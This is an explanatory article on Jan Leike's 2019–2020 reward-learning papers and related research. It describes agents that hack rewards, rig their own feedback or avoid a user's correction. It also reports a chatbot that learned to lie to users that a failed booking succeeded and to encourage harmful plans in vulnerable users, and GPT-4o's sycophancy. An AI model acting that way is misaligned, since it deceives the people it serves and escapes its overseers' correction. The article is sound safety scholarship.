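# Jan Leike's Reward Learning Papers of 2019–2020: ReQueST, EPIC and the Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online

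## Reward modelling at DeepMind and the three papers

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI agent in which one program learns from people's feedback what they want, and another learns to achieve it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, worked on it in the late 2010s at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Around the end of his time there, he co-authored three papers on agents that learn what people want instead of following a goal written by a programmer.

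The underlying technique is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement. The environment then moves to a new state. Each step (state, action, next state) is called a transition, and a sequence of transitions is a trajectory. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. To define which policies are good, someone has to supply a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

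Games have a built-in reward function, the score, but most other tasks don't. If an assistant that answers somebody's email earned one point per answered message, it would do well by replying "Noted" to everything. Adding points for long replies, or for replies that earn a thank-you, would create other problems. No obvious formula rules out an embarrassing email to one's boss, which Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, gave as an example of something nobody wants an agent to try while it learns. The owner of the inbox would easily recognise a bad reply, but would struggle to list in advance everything that could make one bad.

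Small mistakes in the formula matter because the agent pursues only the formula. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Leike described an agent that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game. It got points for running over buoys along the track, so it found a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets high measured reward through behaviour the user did not intend. Leike compared it with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. No human would have played that move, and it turned the game. Both behaviours were unfamiliar, and only the goal of the task distinguishes the brilliant one from the useless one, so forbidding everything unfamiliar would rule out both.

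### The 2018 agenda

Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the plan behind Leike's work at the time in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and proposed learning the reward function. A person watches some of the agent's trajectories and gives feedback, for instance by saying which of two clips is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from this feedback to estimate the reward function the person has in mind. The agent is trained on the model's rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, at the same time as the reward model itself is trained.

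Separating the reward model from the policy has practical advantages. The person needn't comment on every step, which would be impractical for agents that take weeks of playing time to learn one Atari game, or work out which early action caused a late success. Researchers can swap in a better agent without teaching the goal again. They can also check separately whether the reward model is right and whether the policy does what the model rewards.

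The agenda depends on two assumptions. The first is that machine learning can learn a person's intentions accurately enough from data, much as it learned to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining the difference. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike said on the podcast that he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, though he couldn't do one himself. He and his colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, but thought the assumption holds even for these if the user also asks for an explanation of the answer. If judging is easier, people can train agents to do tasks they can't do themselves, which is hard when the agent learns by copying human behaviour.

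The agenda briefly argues that a single reward function could capture everything a user wants, including all the things the agent should leave alone. Let a history be a record of everything the agent did and observed, and let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user would wish. Suppose *H* is not empty, and consider a reward function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in *H*. Any policy that is optimal for this reward function produces behaviour in *H* with probability 1. Strictly, the argument also requires that some policy can stay in *H* whatever the environment does, which does not follow from *H* being non-empty. The argument is easy to make, and Leike and colleagues did not rely on it much. It leaves open whether a neural network could represent such a function, or learn it from a practical amount of feedback.

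The long-term plan was to use reward modelling recursively. Agents trained on simple tasks would help people judge the work of agents on harder ones, so that a person could assess, for example, a chip design too complicated for any expert to understand. Leike, who by December 2019 led DeepMind's agent alignment team, told the Future of Life Institute that this was still only an idea. He thought its success depended on how well a single step of reward modelling works without recursion, and on how errors build up when imperfect models train other models. All three papers concern the single step, which has to work for the recursion to be useful.

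Leike and colleagues listed five challenges, any of which could stop the method from scaling:

- Amount of feedback. With unlimited data from the right situations, even a lookup table could store the correct rewards. People's time costs money, so the reward model has to generalise from what they can afford to label.
- Feedback distribution. Neural networks are usually reliable only on inputs like the ones in their training data, and a learning agent keeps wandering into new places. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets later. A good reward model has to be right about states the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards the good ones and to keep it out of the bad ones.
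- Reward hacking. The agent may exploit a mistake in the reward model, or it may interfere with the process that produces the reward, such as the person's feedback or the computer code. Leike and colleagues called the exploiting of mistakes possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.
- Unacceptable outcomes. A simulation can start again after a disaster. A cooking robot that uses a poisonous ingredient has no such luxury, and must learn that the ingredient is off limits without ever serving it.
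- Reward-result gap. Even with a correct reward function, training may stall, or the agent may explore too little, and the behaviour that comes out is then not the behaviour the reward function favours.

They wrote that the agenda's success was "not guaranteed". They considered only the case of one agent and one user, and left aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve.

### Feedback before or after the fact

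The remedies for these challenges conflict with each other, and the conflict can be traced to an experiment with Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Borja Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze their best fully trained reward model, so that no further feedback could change it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. During training, the agent's reward from the frozen model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

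On the podcast, Leike described such an exploit in the game Hero, where the player earns points by shooting spiders. The agent stood close to a spider, began to shoot and turned away, so the shot missed. The reward model gave reward for this because it resembled a shot about to hit. Since the spider survived, the agent could repeat the exploit many times.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared learned rewards with true game scores in nine games. The two agreed well in some games, including Hero, and badly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The spider trick also occurred in Hero, though not necessarily with the same trained model. A reward model can track the score well on average in the situations people checked and still contain a flaw that an agent will find if it trains for long enough.

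Leike's remedy was to keep a person in the loop. When the agent gets stuck in a loophole, the person sees it and gives more feedback, and the updated reward model stops rewarding the behaviour. Leike and colleagues recommended this online feedback for the first three challenges on their list. From here on, online reward learning means learning the reward function while the agent is already acting to maximise it.

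Such feedback comes only after the agent has acted, so a user sees the bad email only once the agent has sent it. The agenda therefore also calls for off-policy feedback, which is feedback on behaviour the agent has not carried out, to prevent unacceptable outcomes. A user might think of pitfalls in advance and warn against them. Or a generative model, which has learned to produce plausible scenes from the environment, could make up scenarios for the user to judge. Leike and colleagues had doubts about using a generative model. A model that generates states nobody has visited is itself working under distribution shift, and they feared that its videos might leave out important details "or be incomprehensible to humans altogether". They thought descriptions in ordinary language might be more feasible.

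Online learning also has a less obvious problem than late warnings. An agent that acts while it is still learning its reward function can affect the feedback it learns from. Leike and colleagues listed feedback among the things an agent might interfere with, and suggested a possible defence in which the agent plans ahead and rates every possible future by its current reward model, so that it has no reason to change that model. They did not work out in general when a learning process is safe from this kind of influence.

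### Three papers on the single step

Over the next two years, Leike co-wrote three papers that each concern part of this problem. They had different first authors and used different methods, and are best treated as separate work. Only Leike and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had also co-written the 2018 agenda, worked on all three.

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan, Sergey Levine, Legg and Leike released *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* in December 2019, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They asked whether a person can teach an agent about dangerous states that the agent never enters. Their method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"), uses a dynamics model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action, to invent four kinds of behaviour for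 the user to label. An agent starts to act only once the user is satisfied with the reward model. The agenda had raised doubts about using generated scenarios like these. Because the agent pursues a finished reward model, it is important to find loopholes beforehand. Leike and Reddy reported tests on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing video game, with simulated users in place of people. Such tests can show whether the labels suffice to train a safe agent, but not whether a person would understand the invented scenes.

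*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Stuart Armstrong, Leike, Laurent Orseau and Legg, was published in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. It examines what can go wrong when an agent with only "one life" learns its reward function and optimises for it at the same time. One problem is that the agent may steer its own learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. The evidence consists of definitions and proofs. That is a little surprising from Leike, who had done his doctorate on the theory of an idealised agent called AIXI but told the Future of Life Institute that he had since turned to experiments because deep reinforcement learning had so little theory to build on. The proofs concern learning processes in general, so they do not need a theory of deep reinforcement learning, but they also do not estimate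 how often a trained neural network would run into the pitfalls.

Researchers usually evaluated a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. If the policy behaved badly, this test could not show whether the reward function was wrong or the training had failed, which is another instance of the reward-result gap. Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Legg, Stuart Russell and Leike addressed this problem in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They proposed EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that requires no policy training, and supported it with theorems and experiments. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021.

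Leike worked on the ReQueST and *Pitfalls* papers at DeepMind. The final version of the EPIC paper lists him at OpenAI, with a note that he did part of the work at DeepMind. He resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He joined Anthropic the same month and, as of December 2025, co-led its Alignment Science team, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

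## Proofs about agents that learn their reward while acting

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can use feedback as evidence of what people want, but it can also change the feedback to make its own task easier. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when an agent can change the feedback in this way, using a child's choice of career as their running example.

The child is choosing between banking and medicine, and will accept whatever a parent says. It asks one parent, hears "banker" or "doctor", and the episode ends. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because banking is assumed to be the easier way to score. A child who cares only about the final score would prefer to hear "banker". Whether it can get that answer depends on its parents.

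### Two conditions on learning

In this paper, a reward function assigns one number to each complete history, the record of a whole episode. A learning process assigns each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions. In the child's case, it gives the banker function probability 1 for any history in which a parent answers "banker".

This definition covers much that nobody would call learning. For example, an agent that writes "banker" on a piece of paper and then obeys the paper counts as having a learning process. Armstrong and colleagues therefore added two conditions.

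The stronger one is being uninfluenceable. Here the reward function depends only on the environment, which is the rule by which the world responds to the agent's actions. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior (a probability for each candidate) and updates it on what it observes. A process is uninfluenceable if there is some distribution η over reward functions for each environment *μ* such that, for every reward function *R* and complete history *h*:

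P(*R* | *h*) = Σ η(*R* | *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all environments *μ*

The agent's uncertainty about its goal is then just uncertainty about the world.

The weaker condition, being unriggable, uses averages of reward functions, which can be averaged like numbers. In the example, an equal mix of the banker and doctor reward functions gives a reward of 5.5. The learning process gives an average reward function for each history, and averaging these over the histories that a policy might produce gives an average reward function for that policy. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from every point in the episode.

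Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent can't plan to become more confident of something on average, because the expected value of its later belief equals its present belief. For the same reason, if the reward function depends only on the environment, no plan can change the agent's expected reward function.

The child's rule, "do as the parent says", can meet both conditions, one or neither, depending on the prior:

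- The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled.
- All four combinations of answers are equally likely. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. Consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't rule this environment out, yet is certain of the banker function, so η must give banking probability 1 there. A child who hears "doctor" from the father can't rule it out either, and by the same argument η must give medicine probability 1. No distribution can do both.
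- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, and the child picks its career by picking a parent.

### What goes wrong

Suppose that, in the riggable case, asking the mother subtracts one point under both reward functions. The child compares 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her with 1 from asking the father, and asks her. Yet the history with the father gives more reward under both functions, 10 rather than 9 under the banker function and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

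*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* proves that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Its Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages.

The proof constructs a case in which the agent sacrifices reward. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to different expected reward functions. The proof relabels the reward functions so that each pays exactly one point more for *b* than for *a*. This leaves enough freedom to make the function expected after *a* pay 1 for *a*, and the function expected after *b* pay 0 for *b*. The agent therefore takes *a*, although every function favours *b*. Conversely, an unriggable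 process stays unriggable after relabelling, so the sacrifice can't occur. The theorem implies that the structure of a riggable process doesn't prevent the sacrifice, though the particular reward values may.

Unriggable processes have problems too. Armstrong and colleagues described an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its colour. Normally it is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the reward functions, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it presses the switch. But its best plan is to press the switch and lose on purpose, because losing is far easier than winning.

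Theorem 4 shows that requiring the stronger condition, uninfluenceability, isn't enough. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a possibly larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function for every history. The agent's best policy depends only on those two things, so it is the same under both processes. An uninfluenceable process can therefore also make the chess agent press the switch and lose.

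The theorem holds because there are usually many more conceivable environments than histories, which leaves plenty of room to choose η. For the child with four equally likely combinations, the construction assigns these reward functions:

- Both parents say "banker": one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which pays 14.5.
- Both say "doctor": the reverse, which pays −3.5.
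- The parents disagree: an equal mix, which pays 5.5.

A child who hears "banker" from its mother is equally likely to be in the first case or in one where the parents disagree. Averaging 14.5 and 5.5 gives 10, as before. Formally, the child is now learning a fact about the world, but a very strange one. In the chess game, the corresponding fact is how the coin would have landed both with and without the switch pressed. Uninfluenceability guarantees that there is some fact the agent can't alter, but the designer has to choose the right one.

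### The envelope and the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also gave a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put it in. The method is like telling the agent to maximise the function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the real envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

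The general method starts with a harmless default policy, fixed in advance. For each environment, it determines which histories the default policy would have produced and which reward functions the original process would have given for them. The resulting distribution depends only on the environment, so it can serve as η.

To compare this with ordinary learning, Armstrong and colleagues put the child in a 4×3 grid. Money lies one square north of the start (10 points under the banker function) and a stethoscope one square south (1 point under the doctor function). The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east, and each turn subtracts 0.1 points. An agent that has asked neither parent treats both functions as equally likely. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The experiment scores both agents by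 her answer. They trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error, and ran every setup 1,000 times.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent's best policy | Its value by its own count | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
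| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a question whose answer is certain, because only asking fixes the banker function as its reward function. Going straight north would have been better under both functions. In the second row, it avoids a question because asking would likewise fix its reward function. Until it asks, the money counts for half of 10, and the answer would leave the stethoscope as its only goal. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent pursues the wrong goal and scores −0.3.

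The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, since the mother's answer is both the agent's goal and the standard of correctness. The agent would have looked worse if the father's answer had been the standard. The gridworld experiment shows that a simple learning algorithm does find the policies the theory predicts, but it can't show that a given default policy identifies what people want.

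Armstrong and colleagues also conceded that a learning process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want the guarantee must define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is awkward for reward modelling, where people correct the reward model during training because they can't foresee every mistake. Armstrong and colleagues left open whether "almost unriggable" processes could be a workable compromise.

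### What the agent may still do to people

Koen Holtman, who also works on mathematical models of agent safety, liked the paper's aims but thought its approach was probably a dead end. His counterexample is an agent whose reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. The learning process assigns this function whatever happens, so the agent can't influence which function it gets, but it can still raise its score by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman suggested that a useful condition would require modeling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

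The example is sound, and it fits the formal definition because an η can give the smile function probability 1 in every environment. Armstrong and colleagues had said in a footnote that they were studying whether a learning process is bad, not whether the resulting reward function or behaviour is flawed. Given that limit, the example doesn't show that their claim is wrong, but it does show that the claim guarantees a designer less than the word "uninfluenceable" suggests.

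Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treated the two dangers separately. An agent might tamper with its reward function, or it might corrupt the information the function receives, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over its own camera. Drugging the teacher is closer to the second. They drew causal diagrams and looked for paths from an action through the reward function to the reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no reason to tamper.

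Their work also bears on the concession about run-time changes. The 2018 agenda had suggested that an agent should rate possible futures by its current reward model. Everitt and colleagues found that this works only if the agent also plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions. In their test case, the user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function favours rocks, and a visit to the user would correct it. If the agent foresees that the correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this change when planning has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a different function. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds. This result requires that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

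Such an agent doesn't prepare for corrections, whereas a counterfactual agent can plan for several possible goals. But the counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues also warned that an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process may still interrogate the user by force to get information.

All of this assumes that what the user wants is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption and let the person's preferences change in response to the AI. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would love them once converted. The first push toward them scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. An agent that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given by his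 preferences at the time, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared is close to the counterfactual remedy. It scores the agent by the preferences the person would have had if the agent had done nothing. This protects Bob but fails for Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep the dream and never act on it, so the agent pushes him into poetry and makes him miserable. The agent has no incentive to change which preferences count, yet it still changes the person. Each of the eight objectives either allowed this kind of undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many cases the agent could only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the agent already knows how preferences change, so their result concerns the choice of objective and would hold even if learning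 were perfect.

### Systems trained on users' feedback

Experiments with language models offer evidence about whether trained systems manipulate feedback in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations with other language models, which played the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

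In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

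These results only partly match the pitfalls. The simulated users mostly followed a fixed rule for giving ratings, and the chatbot found behaviour that scored well under it. That is reward hacking, or Holtman's drugged teacher, and an uninfluenceable process wouldn't prevent it. The match is closer in one task, where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which changed the state of the user judging it. Williams and colleagues called this setup unrealistic and ran no experiments with real users.

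OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to its GPT‑4o model made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began rolling it back three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI tentatively concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the automated test results were good and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

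This is good evidence that users' approval is a poor stand-in for their interests, but weak evidence for the theorems. OpenAI combined several changes, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, and nothing in it suggests that the model acted to change its future reward function.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), from the same month, proposes something much closer to the formal setting. It predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes its plan for keeping such agents useful. A neural network, guided by the user, would turn measurements from the world into a reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would report how satisfied they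 were, and the network would adjust the reward function while the agent was acting. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton think this continuous interaction may make agents safer, because the agents could notice unintended consequences and adapt.

Byrnes objected that an agent could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to report satisfaction. He also argued that adjusting the reward function doesn't help if every function the network can produce is dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough. Silver had said in a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

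The theorems apply most directly to forced feedback. In Silver and Sutton's plan, the reward function depends on the agent's history with the user, and the user can change it at run time, the kind of process that Armstrong and colleagues expected to be riggable. Whether an agent would exploit this depends on which reward function it optimises, which the quoted passage doesn't specify. The agent has a reason to steer the user's feedback if it maximises its score under whatever reward function it ends up with, but not if it plans by its current function as though that function would never change. Even in the second case, it could still reach for the paint shaker.

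## Experiments with feedback on imagined behaviour

An agent that starts acting only after its reward model is finished can't influence the feedback that trained the model. But the user then has no real behaviour to judge, so ReQueST generates imagined behaviour instead. It is meant for the hard case of safe exploration (learning which states are dangerous without entering them), where the agent knows neither how the environment works nor where the dangers are.

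### How ReQueST works

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built the method from five steps:

1. Collect trajectories without any feedback and train a dynamics model on them. Random actions will do, as will safe demonstrations or records of past failures. If the states are images, another network compresses each one into a short list of numbers for use in the later steps.
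2. Synthesise a trajectory for the user to judge. An optimiser adjusts the states and actions bit by bit to raise a score.
3. Ask the user to label each transition in it good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train an ensemble of four neural-network classifiers on all the labels so far, each from a different random seed. The reward model averages their predictions and attaches a fixed number to each label. In the navigation task, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a transition that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe gets −0.1.
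5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied, and only then deploy an agent. The agent uses the dynamics model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, starts on the one with the highest predicted reward, and keeps replanning.

The choice of queries in step 2 determines how much the user's time is worth. The ideal query would be the one whose answer improves the final agent most. Computing this is intractable, and the designer may not know where the agent will end up working. Reddy and colleagues therefore used four simpler scores. For each score *J*, the optimiser searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

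J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory according to the learned model of the environment's dynamics, and λ is a weight that the designer sets. With λ = 0, the optimiser can combine any states into a trajectory, even if no car could get from one to the next. A larger λ keeps the trajectory realistic but rules out some of the odd situations from which the reward model would learn most. Reddy and colleagues wrote λ = ∞ for the extreme case, in which the dynamics model determines every state after the first.

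| Query | Fault it looks for | Example from Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain: the classifiers disagree most | Behaviour the reward model can't yet judge | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Loopholes that would allow reward hacking | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | A wrong idea of what is unsafe, or too few unsafe examples | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
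| Most novel: farthest from everything labelled so far | Gaps in the data, especially early on, when the uncertainty estimates are poor | The car stands still, because most of the data shows it moving |

The queries also show the user what the reward model has learned. A user can reasonably stop giving feedback when the highest-reward clips look good, the lowest-reward clips look bad, and the clips the model is uncertain about are also hard for a person to judge.

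### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues ran three experiments, each with three random seeds and a simulated user that always labelled transitions correctly. They compared ReQueST with two baselines that collect real trajectories in the training environment. One follows the policy that maximises the current reward model, which was the usual practice, and the other acts at random.

In the navigation task, the agent is a point in a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right during the test, so in the test it has to get around the trap to reach the goal. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models detected none, and their agents entered the trap about 75% of the time and never reached the goal.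 The plotted success rate for ReQueST's agent varied between roughly 60% and 80%, so in some runs it avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal.

The paper also uses this task to show how reward hacking can be caught before deployment. The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations, which showed neutral states on the way up and to the right, then a few good states inside the goal. It extrapolated that going even further up and to the right was good, so at first the highest-reward queries were in the upper right corner, far beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds the highest-reward queries clustered inside the goal. The baselines' reward models did not correct this mistake.

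The example is less conclusive than it looks. When Reddy and colleagues left out one type of query at a time, accuracy in navigation fell only when they left out the most uncertain queries. Leaving out the highest-reward queries did not reduce accuracy, so the other three types must have been enough to correct the mistake.

The navigation task was also very easy for ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues hard-coded the dynamics instead of learning them, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere in the square, so the simulated user was in effect labelling points on a map. They tried only the two extremes of λ and described the set-up as a sanity check. They expected λ = 0 to work best and λ = ∞ to fail, and the results matched.

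Another experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with only the digits 5 to 9 in the training environment and only 0 to 4 in the test environment. ReQueST did much better than sampling from the training environment, but its image generator had learned from all ten digits, so it could produce the digits 0 to 4, which the baseline could not sample. An intermediate λ worked best. Leaving out the queries chosen for uncertainty hurt performance. Leaving out those chosen for novelty hurt at first but helped later, because the novelty queries kept producing similar-looking digits.

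In Car Racing, the agent sees the track from above and should cover as much new road as possible while staying off the grass. ReQueST had to learn the dynamics from images, and the training and test environments were the same. The ReQueST agent's true reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The baselines seldom left the road, so their reward models were trained on few unsafe examples. Accordingly, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most in this task.

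The Car Racing experiments also supported the 2018 agenda's doubt about generated scenarios. Even with a high λ, the optimiser produced trajectories that Reddy and colleagues called incomprehensible, so they had to start each query from a real image and restrict how the optimiser could alter the predictions. In the λ comparison, λ = ∞ did best.

A separate comparison used random samples from the same generative model to test whether the four scores were needed. Random sampling did clearly worse than ReQueST in Car Racing. In the other two tasks, ReQueST's main advantage was faster learning.

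Most of ReQueST's advantage in MNIST and navigation came from distribution shift. When Reddy and colleagues tested the same reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse, because real trajectories from that environment were better training data. The safety claim covers only the labelling stage. The random exploration used to train the dynamics model may enter unsafe states, although that model can then be reused for many tasks.

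### Human contractors in a 3D arena

Leike and Legg also worked on a follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the simulated user with people. The agent moves through a simulated arena that it sees in the first person. Two apples lie in the open and a third is behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent's task is to eat all three apples. In one version it can fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it must not touch two red blocks. Each version came in three sizes, and the smaller ones left less room for error.

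Twenty contractors, told to go everywhere but stay safe, explored for 160 person-hours and produced 15,000 trajectories for training the dynamics model. The feedback took only 10 more hours. A contractor drew a curve over a short clip to show how good each moment was, instead of choosing labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to an edge or a block. The first 500 of these reward sketches covered clips of random actions. Another 200 covered clips that an optimiser had made to get the highest or lowest predicted reward, so this study used only two of the four query types.

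In the version with the edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations in training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning method. All of ReQueST's training violations were falls by the contractors. R2D2 fell more than 900 times even in its best case, but it learned to eat all three apples, while ReQueST's agent averaged two. R2D2 had the advantage of the true reward, which gave a point for each apple and a penalty for each fall. An agent acting at random averaged one apple and fell in about half its episodes.

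Rahtz and colleagues also removed every trajectory with a safety violation, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The deployed agent was about as safe as before. The simulator therefore didn't need examples of falling, presumably because the contractors marked states near the edge as bad.

The learned reward had to be supplemented with a hand-written rule, because an agent rewarded for being close to the nearest apple does best by standing next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was at least 0.7 and fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when the agent ate an apple and the apple vanished. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to make the prediction drop, and then turned back to do it again. ReQueST's queries could not be expected to expose this, because the optimiser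 maximised the learned reward without the bonus.

The original method's good, neutral and unsafe labels worked poorly here. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. Examples of success are more common in Car Racing, where the car frequently reaches new road.

The red blocks tested a simple form of reward tampering. The environment encoded the reward in the distance between the blocks, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart. R2D2 pushed them apart and hardly performed the task. Only ReQueST's agent could perform it, though it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas. Its rewards came from a model of what people had sketched, so moving the blocks earned it nothing. But the contractors' instructions had told them that the blocks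 were off limits. The experiment therefore shows that ReQueST can teach an agent to avoid a known kind of tampering, but does not show whether its queries would reveal an unknown kind.

The dynamics model was the weakest part. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions could degrade into a jumble of colours. More feedback would not have helped much, since performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. The simulator also wasn't good enough to test a finished agent over a whole episode, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings based on the agent's performance in the actual arena. They acknowledged that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world task.

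ReQueST also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a state close to one. Some dangers come without warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues considered the assumption reasonable for current tasks but possibly too strong for future systems, which might tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

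### Later work on generated behaviour

Researchers do not seem to have adopted ReQueST itself. Those outside the original group have mainly used it as a baseline, but have kept the idea of asking for feedback on generated behaviour.

In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues compared an adapted version of ReQueST with their own method for learning to arrange objects from one demonstration. In eight simulated tasks, ReQueST failed to learn a reward function that generalised. It also did worse than their method in a test with three people, who answered 30 queries for each method. The comparison provides little evidence about safe exploration. The adapted version had no "unsafe" label and generated queries differently, and their method had built-in assumptions about spatial relations that suited the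 tasks.

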